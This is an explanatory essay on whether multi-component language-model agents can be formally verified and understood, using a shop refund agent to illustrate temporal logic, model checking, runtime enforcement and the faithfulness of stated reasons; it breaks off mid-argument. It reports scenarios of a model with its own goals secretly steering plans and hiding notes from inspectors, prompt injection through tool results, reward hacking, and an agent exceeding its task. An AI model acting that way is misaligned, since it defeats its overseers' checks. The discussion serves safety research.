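# Can AI agents built from several language-model components be verified and understood?

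## What is a multi-component agent, and what would it mean to verify or understand one?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model selects actions and other software carries them out. The actions can be low-stakes, like a database search, or high-stakes, like a bank payment. A language model is a neural network that by itself only continues text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving among the fields where such agents are now used.

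Many agents have several components, which are parts that the system calls separately. A component can be a language-model call with its own instructions, a tool, a memory store, or a program that checks results. An ordinary program, called the orchestration code, determines which component runs next and what input it gets.

Because an agent's actions can be hard to undo, people who run one want to know whether it will follow a given rule, and whether they can tell from its parts and messages what it is doing and why. Research on making agents follow rules is young. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and found 38 studies that met their criteria. They gave the evidence for seven of the nine main claims in that literature their lowest certainty grade.

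### Models, prompts, tool calls and the loop

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, "I went to the" might continue with "market" or "beach". The starting text, called the prompt, may contain the developer's instructions, a customer's email and the results of earlier steps. The model receives all of these as one sequence of tokens.

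Because the program samples, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Sumers and colleagues count this randomness as a difficulty, but they put opacity first, since the probabilities come from billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as rules. For contrast, they reproduce a thermostat that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1972 as a production system, a program made of explicit if-then rules. One of its four rules turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A reader can work out from the rules what the thermostat will do at 65 degrees, but nobody can work out from a language model's parameters what it will do with a customer's email.

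A tool call is a text request in the model's output that makes other software act. For example, the model might output `lookup(order 4417)`. The surrounding code recognises the format, runs the database query and adds the answer to the next prompt, also as text. A tool that returns a web page or an email therefore adds untrusted text from outside to the prompt, and that text may contain instructions the user never gave.

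Most agents repeat this exchange in a loop. The model first writes its reasoning, which developers call a thought, and then a tool call. The software runs the tool and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt for the next round. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the code reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Developers often call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. According to Sumers and colleagues, the model in the earliest language agents turned a description of the situation directly into an action, without writing any reasoning first. Later designs also use the model for actions that change only the agent's own state, such as storing a fact in memory or retrieving one.

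A refund agent for an online shop is an example of a multi-component agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. One model call, the reader, turns the email into a short record: order 4417, refund wanted, item damaged. A second model call, the planner, receives that record and calls a tool that looks up the order and returns the price, £40, and the delivery date. The planner then calls a second tool, which asks a member of staff for approval. If she approves, the planner calls a third tool, which pays the refund. The trace of the run is the ordered log of all these messages, calls and results. The shop has one firm rule for the agent, which is that it must not pay a refund before a member of staff approves it.

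### From one prompt to a fixed design

A developer could build this agent with a prompt-based or a compositional design. In a prompt-based design, written instructions to one model specify most of the rules and the order of work. The prompt would set out the refund policy, describe the three tools and include a line such as "always obtain approval before you pay". The code would do little more than pass on tool calls and return results. In a compositional design, code fixes the components, their inputs and outputs, and the permitted order of steps. The program would call the reader, then the planner, and would allow use of the payment tool only after the approval tool had returned a yes.

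The difference is in what determines the order of steps. Sumers and colleagues treat prompting as a simple form of control flow, the part of a program that determines which step follows which. The model's parameters rank possible outputs, and the prompt changes the ranking. On that account, the line about approval makes an early payment less likely, perhaps much less likely, but the model can still produce one. A correct `if` statement in front of the payment tool prevents an early payment altogether.

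*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines composed agents mathematically. It takes language to be the set of all token sequences, up to some maximum length, that can be formed from a finite vocabulary. A module, which can be a model or a tool, is a function from such a sequence to a probability distribution over such sequences. An agent template is a directed graph whose nodes are modules. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node's output is input to the second, and a node can run once all the nodes with arrows into it have delivered their outputs. The graph may not contain cycles, but a template can emit information about its state and take it in again in the next period. An agent's loop of thought, action and observation can therefore be represented as a series of passes through the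 same graph.

The systems that Liu and colleagues describe in these terms vary widely in structure. The simplest graph has a single node. Liu and colleagues use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, in which one model writes out a long chain of reasoning and no outside code divides the work. An agent built around such a model has to get its rules from the prompt. PaL, a system from 2023, falls between the two extremes. A model writes a short program, an interpreter executes it, and the result becomes the answer. The code around PaL fixes the handover from model to interpreter, but the model still decides the content of each program. The most structured example is an agent that recommends what to say in a situation the user describes. Its five parts list advice, write candidate messages from combinations of that advice, build profiles of the likely audience, simulate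 how each audience would react, and combine the results to find the best message.

The number of parts does not determine where a design falls on this range. The Modular Agentic Planner, also from Liu and colleagues' survey, has six modules, including separate ones that split up the task, propose actions, monitor errors and predict the next state. A language model implements every module, even the one that coordinates the others, so part of the order of work depends on a model's output. A graph also does not restrict what messages contain, because in the formal definition every module accepts and returns arbitrary text. For the refund agent, a developer might require the reader to return an order number and one of three request types, and reject anything else. Compositional design in the full sense includes such limits on the messages between modules.

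### The refund rule in temporal logic

Before anyone can prove that the agent obeys the shop's rule, the rule needs an exact form, a specification. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In it the refund rule is:

(not refund) W approve

W stands for "weak until". A run satisfies "p W q" if p holds at every step before the first step at which q holds. If q never holds, p must hold for the whole run. If each step of the refund agent's trace contains one event, the formula means that every refund comes after an approval.

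W is called "weak" to distinguish it from the strong until, U, which also requires q to occur at some point. With U in place of W, a run in which the member of staff refuses and the agent pays nothing would count as a violation, which the shop would not want. Four short runs show how W and U differ and what neither covers.

| Events in order | (not refund) W approve | (not refund) U approve |
|---|---|---|
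| look up, request approval, approve, refund | satisfied | satisfied |
| look up, request approval, refuse | satisfied | violated |
| look up, refund, request approval, approve | violated | violated |
| look up, request approval, approve, refund, refund | satisfied | satisfied |

In the last run, the agent pays twice on one approval, and the formula allows it. The formula also doesn't require the approval to be for the same order or the same amount. A shop that wants these guarantees needs a longer formula that includes order numbers. The events must be chosen carefully too, so that `approve` means a person agreed and not just that approval was requested.

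Dantas and colleagues build their general definitions in the same way. A plan is a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state just before it. A safety property is a temporal-logic formula about those actions and states. A plan satisfies the property if the trace it produces makes the formula true. Because plans end, they use a version of the logic for finite traces.

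### Testing, proof and enforcement

The shop can test the agent by running it on many emails and examining each trace. This shows whether the rule held in those runs and supports a statistical inference about others. Suppose that 1,000 test runs contain no early refund. If the true rate of violations were 3 in 1,000, a test of this size would still find none about one time in twenty, so the shop cannot confidently exclude that rate. With 100,000 requests a year, that rate would mean about 300 unapproved refunds. The inference also assumes that future emails resemble the test emails. A fraudster who keeps rewriting his message until the agent pays deliberately violates that assumption.

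Formal verification can support a much broader claim. It is a mathematical proof that every behaviour of a model of the system meets the specification. "Model" here means a mathematical description of the agent, typically a set of states and the possible moves between them, not the neural network. The description does not need to predict what the planner will output. It can allow any output and include the code that guards the payment tool. If every path to a refund in this description first passes through an approval, the proof covers even emails that nobody has thought of. A checker is sound if it never approves a system that, as modelled, can break the rule. This approach can guarantee very little about a purely prompt-based agent. Its code forwards whatever tool call the language model produces, so a description that allows any output also allows a refund before approval. Ruling that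 out would require proving a fact about the language model's parameters, which nobody can read.

A proof about the refund agent applies only to the agent as modelled. It assumes that the description matches the code in use, that money can leave only through the payment tool, and that the system records `approve` only when a member of staff has agreed. If a developer later adds a tool for store credit and leaves it out of the description, the theorem remains true but the shop can still lose money. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points of the approach, along with specifications that miss the intended meaning.

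They also use "verification" more loosely, for any check of whether a plan satisfies a property, before, during or after the agent carries it out. Checking one plan is easier than proving something about a design, because a plan is a finite list that a program can go through step by step. But the result applies only to that plan, and an agent that reads new observations after every action may depart from it.

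In runtime enforcement, a program between the agent and its tools checks each proposed action during the run and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule. This suits the refund rule because a violation happens at a definite step and can be recognised from what has happened so far. The program only has to remember whether an approval has occurred and block any refund until one has. If every payment passes through the program and the program is correct, no run can violate the rule, whatever the planner outputs. Enforcement can also be combined with proof, because a program this short is itself a good candidate for proof.

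Blocking a payment does not settle the customer's complaint, and an agent that does nothing never breaks the refund rule. Dantas and colleagues therefore judge enforcement mainly by the safe success rate, which is the share of all tasks completed both correctly and within the safety rule. If the agent handles 100 requests and reaches the right outcome in 70, but in 20 of those 70 it pays before anyone has approved, its safe success rate is 50%.

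### What people can see in an agent

A proof that the agent obeys the refund rule would not explain why it offered this customer a refund. People have to understand the agent to explain that, and they may mean any of three things when they call an agent transparent.

They may mean that its structure is readable, in that the design shows what the components are, what each one receives and which can follow which. The compositional refund agent has this property, while the prompt-based version shows one model and a list of tools. Most people would find a page of plain English easier to read than orchestration code, but the page describes what the developer wants to happen, and the code is what runs. A component's name may also describe only what the developer wants. A box labelled "monitor" may be a language-model call with instructions to monitor, and the label does not establish that the call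 catches errors. The templates that Liu and colleagues credit with "a tremendous degree of interpretability" specify roles, order and flow of data, which makes the structure readable. Theirs is a position paper, and the definition of the templates does not by itself establish what caused a particular output.

A prompt-based agent can also have a readable trace. If the shop keeps a full log in ordinary words, an auditor can see that the agent looked up order 4417, asked for approval, received it and paid. As long as the log is accurate, she can use it alone to check whether the agent followed the refund rule, and she can ignore the reasons the planner gave.

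The third meaning concerns the faithfulness of those reasons, which is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what caused the output. Suppose the planner writes, "The item arrived broken and the policy allows a refund," but would have proposed the refund for an intact kettle too, so long as the customer threatened a bad review. The message is clear and plausible, but wrong about the cause. Faithfulness can't be measured by reading more of the log, because someone has to change the supposed cause, for instance by making the kettle intact and leaving the threat in place, and see whether the proposal changes. The refund rule can hold without faithful messages, but the member of staff who decides based on the planner's summary depends on them.

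An older idea from the philosophy of mind gives this last meaning a stricter form. In *Microfunctionalism* (1989), part of his book *Microcognition*, the philosopher Andy Clark described a system as semantically transparent when the items its program manipulates correspond neatly to the concepts people ordinarily use to describe what the system is doing. He associated such systems with classical cognitivism, which depicts the mind as a manipulator of large, high-level symbols. Connectionism, which explains the mind through networks of many simple units, deliberately gives up that correspondence. Clark argued that the inner workings of such a network do not map neatly onto our everyday descriptions of beliefs and purposes. Smolensky had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, where he argued that the numerical variables in a connectionist system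 stand for features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use to describe the task.

Newell and Simon's thermostat easily meets Clark's standard, because "the furnace is off" is both what an observer would say and a condition that one of the rules tests. Language models are neural networks, so they belong on the connectionist side. Clark was writing about theories of the mind, so applying his idea to software agents extends it, and a multi-component agent is an awkward case because it mixes the two kinds of system. For such an agent, semantic transparency means that the parts and messages have meanings people can read and that these meanings match what drives the behaviour. A field named `approved` in the refund agent's code can satisfy both conditions, since its value alone determines whether the payment tool becomes available. The reader's note that the item is damaged satisfies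 the first condition but may not satisfy the second. The planner, another neural network, may propose payment because of the damage or because of some other feature of the text, and the trace could look the same either way.

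## Why were agents built from parts expected to be easier to understand and check?

The case for building agents from parts developed in 2023, soon after AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared. These open-source programs called a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal the user typed in. They stored the goal, the task list and the results so far as ordinary sentences outside the neural network, where anyone could read and edit them. Several writers on AI safety concluded that such agents would be easier to check than a single trained network, whose aims exist only in its parameters.

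The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out the argument at length in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They define a language agent as a system that uses a language model for most of its processing and keeps its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files, in natural language. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that includes a job and some goals. The program adds whatever the inhabitant observes to a long list of sentences, and the model rates each sentence for importance. The program then puts the most relevant sentences into a prompt, and the model writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. A person could find out why he was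 talking to his neighbours by reading his file.

Proponents argue that people can give such an agent its goal in words, and that its code makes the stored goals, beliefs and plans determine what it does. On this view, observers can predict and explain the agent's behaviour much as they do another person's. Proponents also argue that the underlying model has no practical way to bypass this arrangement, and that developers are likely to build such agents because the agents are capable and easy to use. Critics have disputed each of these claims.

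### Giving the goal in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score often fails to capture what the designer wants. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, agents trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and kept collecting them even when they had far more keys than chests. A designer could tell a language agent to put the red bricks on the blue ones, or explain that keys are useful only for opening chests, and rely on the language model's general knowledge to fill in what the instructions left out.

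This argument rested on what GPT-4 appeared to understand, and the essay reports no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent. One objection is that sentences are ambiguous too. Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer, reported in 2023 that he had asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to alert the UK tax authority. Seth Herd (2023), in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, accepts that an agent may faithfully pursue its stated goal under an interpretation its creators never intended. A written goal is easier to inspect and correct than a reward function, but it isn't a complete specification. An agent told to "refund customers whose goods arrived damaged" would still have to decide whether a dented box counts.

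### From stored sentences to behaviour

An agent can be readable even if its stored sentences don't have their ordinary meaning. Suppose the code writes the opposite of each task into the task list, then reverses it when reading the task back. "Do not refund order 4417" would then lead to a refund. Someone who saw only the list would be misled, but knowing the code would let them translate it correctly. Stored text therefore reveals the agent's aims only to people who know how the code uses it.

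Code controls which sentences enter the prompt, but not how the network responds to them. In 2023 researchers found that certain odd strings, which they named glitch tokens, made some models in the GPT-3 family behave erratically in ways unrelated to what the strings seemed to mean. Later models did not have those particular faults, but the discovery showed that a network's response to text can differ from what any reader would expect, even without any attempt at concealment.

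More generally, the decisive reasoning may happen inside a single model call. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's workings are unreadable and that language agents may do little to change this. They reply that human brains are unreadable in the same sense, yet people explain each other's actions well enough by citing beliefs and desires. They also argue that if someone asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match how it would change the plan in different circumstances. Researchers could test this claim, but they offer no such test in the essay.

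A commenter on Herd's essay argued that a powerful model will have intuitions that affect its plans but that no sentence expresses, and that a safety method centred on language will miss them. Herd agreed that the method was imperfect but replied that other approaches based on neural networks were worse. His reply gives a reason to prefer a language agent to one large opaque network, but it does not show that the agent's log explains its decisions.

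A designer can limit how much reasoning stays hidden. A network does limited computation for each token, so long chains of reasoning generally must pass through written text. Herd recommends giving each call a small piece of the problem, partly because models do not always follow the steps they write down. In the refund agent, an auditor can compare the reader's short record with the email, which is much easier than judging a single call that reads the complaint, applies the policy and decides the payment.

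### Could the model work around the structure?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, GPT-10, that has developed goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think the agent's structure makes this very difficult. The model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent, and it has no information about the agent's design. Its parameters stay fixed while the agent runs, so to pursue a long plan it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. They also suggest that an older model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan for danger, or that the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

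A commenter replied that developers already train models further by rewarding responses that people prefer. This training judges whole answers rather than single tokens, and he argued that it in effect informs the model that it will be the basis of an agent. The authors asked him to imagine being the model, receiving an endless stream of unrelated prompts and keeping no memory of any of them. Occasionally, a prompt asks how someone with certain beliefs would act. To exploit the agent, the model would have to work out that this prompt came from a system that can act in the world, form a plan to manipulate that system, and store the plan so that a later call could find it but a human inspector could not.

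This is difficult, though perhaps less so than it looks. A prompt that lists three failed attempts at a problem, each in the model's own style, is strong evidence that the model is being called in a loop. The model may not need to store a plan either. If it tends to form the same plan in similar situations, it can work the plan out again on each call without leaving notes.

The exchange ended in a disagreement about what developers would build. The commenter expected them to train special versions of models for agent work. The authors answered that such a system was "something quite different from a language agent", and that less safe designs did not refute a claim about a safer one. That is a fair defence of the architecture, but their estimate of the overall risk also depends on people using it. They start from estimates by Joseph Carlsmith that imply about a 10% chance of catastrophe from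 loss of control, given that AI with general human-level abilities exists. The figure falls to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how large a reduction they assume at each step. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and already include the authors' judgement that language agents would probably be widely used.

### Dividing the work among roles and reviewers

Other proposals from 2023 relied less on the aims of any one agent. In a role architecture, some model calls propose plans and others evaluate them. A person chooses a plan using the models' explanations, and further calls carry it out in small steps that people can review and revise. Each call has a set input and a limited range of actions, and by default it retains nothing from earlier calls. One model can fill all the roles with different prompts, so adding a check takes more computing time but doesn't require hiring another person.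 The main addition is tolerance of error, since the models only have to do roughly what people want most of the time, provided that the stakes of each output are low enough for someone to catch the exceptions.

Herd worked out the reviewing role in more detail. Before the agent acts, its code sends the plan to a new call of the model, which receives none of the discussion that produced the plan. The code uses scripted prompts to ask how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Further calls estimate how likely each bad outcome is, and ordinary code averages the estimates. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system revises the plan or asks a person. Herd expects developers to adopt such reviews willingly, since adding a check for harmful plans takes little extra work once the agent already checks for ineffective ones.

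He acknowledges that the planner's text can sway the reviewer, for example by describing the plan as very safe and beneficial, and that developers will be tempted to weaken a reviewer that vetoes too much. He guesses that an agent near human ability would exchange hundreds to millions of prompts and responses for every useful plan. That is often too many for people to read, so other AI systems would have to help read them. He concludes that internal review alone could not make an agent trustworthy enough to run unsupervised.

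Copies of one model are also likely to share their mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one harmful plan in ten and err independently, all three will miss the same plan one time in a thousand. If they make the same mistakes, all three may miss one in ten. Using several different models, as Herd suggests, would help to the extent that their errors differ.

He also hopes that clever arrangements of calls can make up for blind spots. His example is Tree of Thoughts, a program that has GPT-4 propose partial solutions, evaluate them and abandon the poor ones. It raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 74% on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24. The result counts in favour of structure, but it also supports an objection, because someone who had tested only the model would have seen the 4% and badly underestimated what the whole system could do.

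Combining components can also introduce new faults. For example, an agent with a small memory store might start keeping working notes in its log database if it can both read and write to it. The design diagram would then no longer show where the agent's information is. Denying the agent permission to read the logs is a simple fix, but someone has to think of it. The modular structure that helps an inspector find the agent's goal or prompt would also make them easier for the agent to change if it can edit its own code. Sumers and colleagues regard such changes as much riskier than storing a new fact. Their example shopping assistant can record its conversations with customers but has read-only access to the stock list and its own code.

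### Aims from code and aims from training

People checking an agent also need to know where its goal-directed behaviour comes from. It may come from the scaffolding, the code and prompts around the model that state a goal and turn the model's answers into further prompts, in which case people can read and replace the goal. It may instead come from fine-tuning, further training that adjusts the model's parameters. Developers who fine-tune a model to succeed at long tasks know which behaviour scored well, but many different aims could have produced the same score. On this view, fine-tuning a model to give honest answers is reasonable, but fine-tuning it to achieve things effectively in the world is much less so.

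The two sources can also combine, as when an agent has readable scaffolding around a model that acquired aims in training. Its messages would look just as clear, but they would be weaker evidence of its plans, because those aims might lead the model to misstate them. This worry goes further than the objection about hidden reasoning, because training itself could favour misleading text.

A common objection to relying on scaffolding is based on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems that people designed by hand. Readable scaffolding might be overtaken too. Its defenders reply that Sutton's lesson concerns how to train models, and that a very general model can still work inside a structured process. Developers could also have a computer search for better scaffolding only among designs that people can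 read. This restriction might reduce performance, and the size of the loss would have to be measured.

### How much to leave to the language model

Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed a stricter approach in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It aimed for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", so that people could know in advance what a system can and cannot do, without first having to ensure that a very general system has good aims. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) The central idea is to avoid powerful systems trained end to end, which Conjecture calls "Magical". Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks and building AI "by component, using LLMs sparingly". It lists adding agents on top of a general language model as part of the risky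 default path. Herd, as well as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, accepted a general model at the centre as long as its plans were readable.

Conjecture withheld most technical details because it believed other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. The missing details made the proposal hard to assess. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objects that outsiders would have to take any safety properties on trust, just as they do with black-box models, and that other developers might copy the new architecture without the same caution. In the discussion of *Cognitive Emulation*, one commenter complained that the plan was unconnected to other safety work and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another thought its difference from other work was a merit, since researchers mostly do not know how to make AI safe. Neither commenter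 addressed whether a bounded system could also be useful enough for people to choose it.

Sumers and colleagues also wanted agents to be "structured and modular", but mainly for engineering reasons. Shared terms would let researchers compare designs, and a company could test a component once and use it in many agents. Their advice on how much to rely on code rather than the model is nearly the opposite of Conjecture's. They say agent code is easy to interpret but "often brittle", because it handles variable outputs poorly and covers only the situations its designer foresaw. They therefore recommend using code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for known weaknesses of the model.

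The refund agent shows why both recommendations have some merit. If a customer offers to keep the dented kettle for half the price, the request may fit none of the reader's three types, and the code will then reject it, though a prompt-based agent could have handled it easily. A language model therefore suits reading emails, but rigid code suits the payment step, because the shop wants no exceptions to the approval rule, however good the customer's reasons.

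### After training for long agent tasks

Sumers and colleagues asked in 2023 whether stronger models would make this structure unnecessary. They imagined a future model, GPT-N, that would list possible actions, simulate each one and keep its whole memory in a very long prompt. Its successor might do all of this inside the network, without outputting the steps as text. They thought either extreme was unlikely in the near future.

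Developers have since moved partly toward training special models for agent work, as the commenter expected. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI described an agent it had trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. The model learned to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack. In AutoGPT, the surrounding code had organised much of that work.

Training models on complete agent tasks does the most damage to the claim that a model has no way around the agent's structure. A model that has practised thousands of these tasks no longer resembles one that answers unrelated prompts without knowing their purpose. Its outputs have been rewarded for their effects many steps later, which is the pressure that the claim assumed was absent. Herd wrote that there is no direct pressure towards deception in an agent "that is not further trained with reinforcement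 learning", a condition that agents trained on long tasks do not meet. Such training also brings back the flawed reward function that written goals were supposed to replace, because a score has shaped how the model pursues a task even though the user still gives it in words.

The language that models use has stayed more readable than critics feared, but developers may now have to give up some performance to keep it that way. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples. Its written reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance. The training mostly used problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the result may not carry over to long agent tasks.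 Herd had argued that training would tend to add hidden information to a text rather than reverse its meaning. R1-Zero does not refute him, because text can be hard to read without being deceptive.

Training the model largely doesn't affect the claims about code, because it doesn't change the surrounding program. That program determines whether a reviewer sees the planner's reasoning, whether the agent can edit its own instructions, and whether the payment tool is available before a staff member gives approval.

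## What can be proved about an agent's design before it runs?

A proof about the program around the model can still hold however many times the model is replaced. To get such a proof, researchers assume only that each model call returns something of the right type. In the refund agent, the reader must return a record with an order number and one of three request types, and the planner must return a move that the code accepts, such as asking for approval, paying or stopping. The proof has to hold for every such move.

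This worst-case treatment makes the problem manageable because the planner can affect the shop only through a few moves, and a program can trace the consequences of each. The rest is ordinary code, for which computer scientists have had proof methods for decades.

### Model checking the refund agent

Model checking exhaustively searches a mathematical description of a system for a run that breaks a rule. A small graph can describe the refund agent. It leaves out the order lookup and any request that staff refuse, since both return the agent to the planner without changing anything the rule depends on. The `approve` step means a member of staff has said yes.

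| Step | Possible next steps, original design | Possible next steps, repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| read | plan | plan |
| plan | approve, refund, end | approve, end |
| approve | plan | plan, refund |
| refund | end | end |

The rule must also be written in a form that a search can use. This form is a monitor, a simple machine that reads the steps as they occur and stores only what matters to the rule. The monitor for the refund rule starts in the state "not approved". From there, an `approve` step moves it to "approved", a `refund` step moves it to "violated", and any other step leaves it unchanged. Once it reaches "approved" or "violated", it stays there.

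The search explores pairs, each made up of a step in the graph and the monitor's state after that step. With five steps and three states there are at most 15 pairs. In the original design the search starts at (read, not approved), and the only move from there leads to (plan, not approved). The planner then has three moves, which lead to (approve, approved), (end, not approved) and (refund, violated). The last pair breaks the rule. Tracing back from it to the start gives the run read, plan, refund as a counterexample. This run shows the developer that the code accepts a payment request from the planner before anyone has approved anything. The result holds whether or not any real planner would make that request.

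The repair is to allow `refund` only directly after `approve`. The search of the repaired design reaches seven pairs:

- (read, not approved)
- (plan, not approved)
- (end, not approved)
- (approve, approved)
- (plan, approved)
- (refund, approved)
- (end, approved)

None of the seven pairs contains "violated". The agent can go back and forth between the planner and the approval step any number of times, so the design has infinitely many runs, but each run is a path through these pairs. Once every move from a listed pair leads to a pair already on the list, the search has covered runs of any length and the proof is complete.

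The repaired design also stops the agent from paying twice in one run, which the formula would have allowed, because `refund` leads only to `end`. But the graph contains no order numbers. If the planner gets approval for order 4417 and the code then lets it fill in the payment request, it could write 4471. The developer can prevent this by having the code copy the order number and amount from the approved request into the payment. To prove that the copying works, the developer can add one arbitrary order to the description and follow only the events that concern it. This keeps the description finite, and the proof holds for every order as long as the code treats all order numbers alike.

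A developer might instead let the planner request the payment and put an `if` statement in front of the payment tool. That design is just as safe, but a search that follows the arrows and ignores their conditions would still report the path `read`, `plan`, `refund` as a violation. Because such a search covers every run that can occur and some that can't, it can raise false alarms but can't miss a violation in the graph it receives. The developer can remove this false alarm by splitting the planner into two steps. The step before approval leads only to `approve` or `end`, and the step after approval can also lead to `refund`.

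### Reading the graph from the agent's code

Established model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV can search far larger graphs than this one, but someone must first translate the system into the checker's input language. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an eight-step email workflow that takes about 60 lines in SPIN's language. Few developers would rewrite those lines after every change to an agent. The paper's tool, also called Agentproof, instead reads the graph from the agent's code, if the developer built the agent with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, four common agent libraries. The tool labels each node by kind, such as model call, tool, router or human, then runs the kind of search described above and six structural checks.

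One of those checks has a stricter version that suits the refund rule and needs no temporal logic. The developer lists the sensitive tools, and the program deletes every human node from the graph and looks for a remaining path from the start to any of those tools. In the original refund design, deleting `approve` leaves the path read, plan, refund, so the check fails. In the repaired design, deleting `approve` leaves no path to `refund`, so the check passes. Passing shows only that every path to a sensitive tool goes through a person. The check ignores the person's answer, so a workflow that asked for approval and then paid even after a refusal would also pass.

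Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, modelled on the libraries' tutorials and on known mistakes. Each had 5 to 12 nodes. Five of the workflows contained a structural defect. In one, an email assistant drafted replies to normal-priority messages but had no arrow from the draft to the sending step, so those replies would silently have gone unsent. In another, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever, with no way to reach the end of the workflow. Ten of the 18 workflows had no human step.

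These rates do not show how common such defects are in practice, because the team planted the defects to test whether the tool would find them. Xavier and colleagues judged one of the ten alarms false because the task was low-risk. They report a precision of 75% for this check, meaning that 75% of the clear-cut alarms were correct. With one false alarm, that implies three correct ones, so the need for a human was arguable in the other six workflows.

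The search for violations of temporal rules found a path in one workflow on which the agent drafted an email without the required human review. The team also tested each workflow with ten random runs, but none of them took that path. The structural checks were fast, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

The language in which developers write these temporal rules is more restrictive. It has seven forms, and none of them refers to the past, whereas the refund rule requires an approval to have come earlier. The form for "until" would serve if a developer could write "not refund" on its left-hand side, but the grammar accepts only plain events there. One of the team's example policies shows the difficulty. Its purpose is to require approval for software deployments, and it has this form:

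`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

Under the tool's definitions, an agent breaks this rule only if it deploys twice without an approval in between. An agent that deploys once and never asks for approval therefore complies. The equivalent rule for the shop would let the agent pay first and ask later, and a sound search could prove that the agent follows that rule. This is why people need to check separately what a formal rule means. All 15 policies that the team wrote fit the seven forms, but the team also designed the language and acknowledges the bias.

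A proof of this kind also depends on whether the extracted graph matches the running code. For LangGraph, the tool recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. An approval step named `manager_signoff` would therefore count as a model call and cause a false alarm. A model call named `humanize_reply` would count as a human step, which is more dangerous because the check would treat a payment that follows it as supervised. The tool otherwise extracted every node and arrow correctly in 27 test cases, but these were simplified examples, not agents from real projects. Some libraries also let an agent add members or change its transitions while it runs. The proof then describes an outdated graph, unless the developer forbids such changes or repeats the check after each one.

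Xavier and colleagues suggest that companies run the tool automatically on every proposed change to a workflow, which could catch a malicious edit that bypasses an approval step. They have not tested it against an attacker who tries to evade it. Limited testing is common in this literature. Dantas and colleagues rated 12 of their 38 studies at high risk of bias. These were preprints and early-stage papers with weaknesses such as trials in a single domain or claims without figures.

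### Types and bounded loops

A graph search treats each step as little more than a name, so it can't check whether the output of one component fits the input of the next. Programming languages check this with types. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) applies types to agents by extending the lambda calculus, a notation in which every program consists of functions. In its typed form, each function has a declared kind of input and output, and a checker rejects any program in which these don't match.

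A model call in this calculus is an oracle, a function from text to text whose inner workings the theory doesn't specify. Tools are also oracles. Other constructs join functions in sequence, choose between branches, store values in memory, or guard an output with a test. Liu proves that a well-typed agent either returns a result of its declared type or stops because a guard failed, an error the developer provided for. It can't reach a state for which the rules of the calculus define no next step.

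This theorem, called type safety, guarantees little about how an agent behaves. The calculus has only one basic type, text, so "refund approved" and "refund refused" have the same type. A language with richer types could come closer to enforcing the shop's rule. Its payment tool could accept only a value of type "approval", which only the approval tool could create. The checker would then reject any program that called the payment tool without one.

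The loop of thought, action and observation has its own construct, fix_n, where n is the maximum number of rounds. Two rules define it:

fix_0 e v → v

fix_n e v → e (fix_{n−1} e) v

Here v is the current text and e is the body of the loop. The body receives v and a function that runs the rest of the loop with one fewer round. It can return a text, which ends the loop, or call that function to continue. When n reaches 0, the loop returns its input unchanged. An agent limited to 20 rounds is therefore an instance of fix_20.

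Liu uses these rules to show that evaluating fix_n takes at most n unfoldings (uses of the second rule), whatever the model outputs, provided that each call returns. A run therefore costs at most n times the price of the most expensive call. With 20 rounds at one cent per call, Liu puts the maximum at 20 cents.

The proof of the first bound relies on the body calling the rest of the loop at most once. The typing rules don't require this. They require only that the body have the type (τ → τ) → (τ → τ), which means that it takes a function from τ to τ and returns another such function. The following body has that type:

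λs. λx. s (s x)

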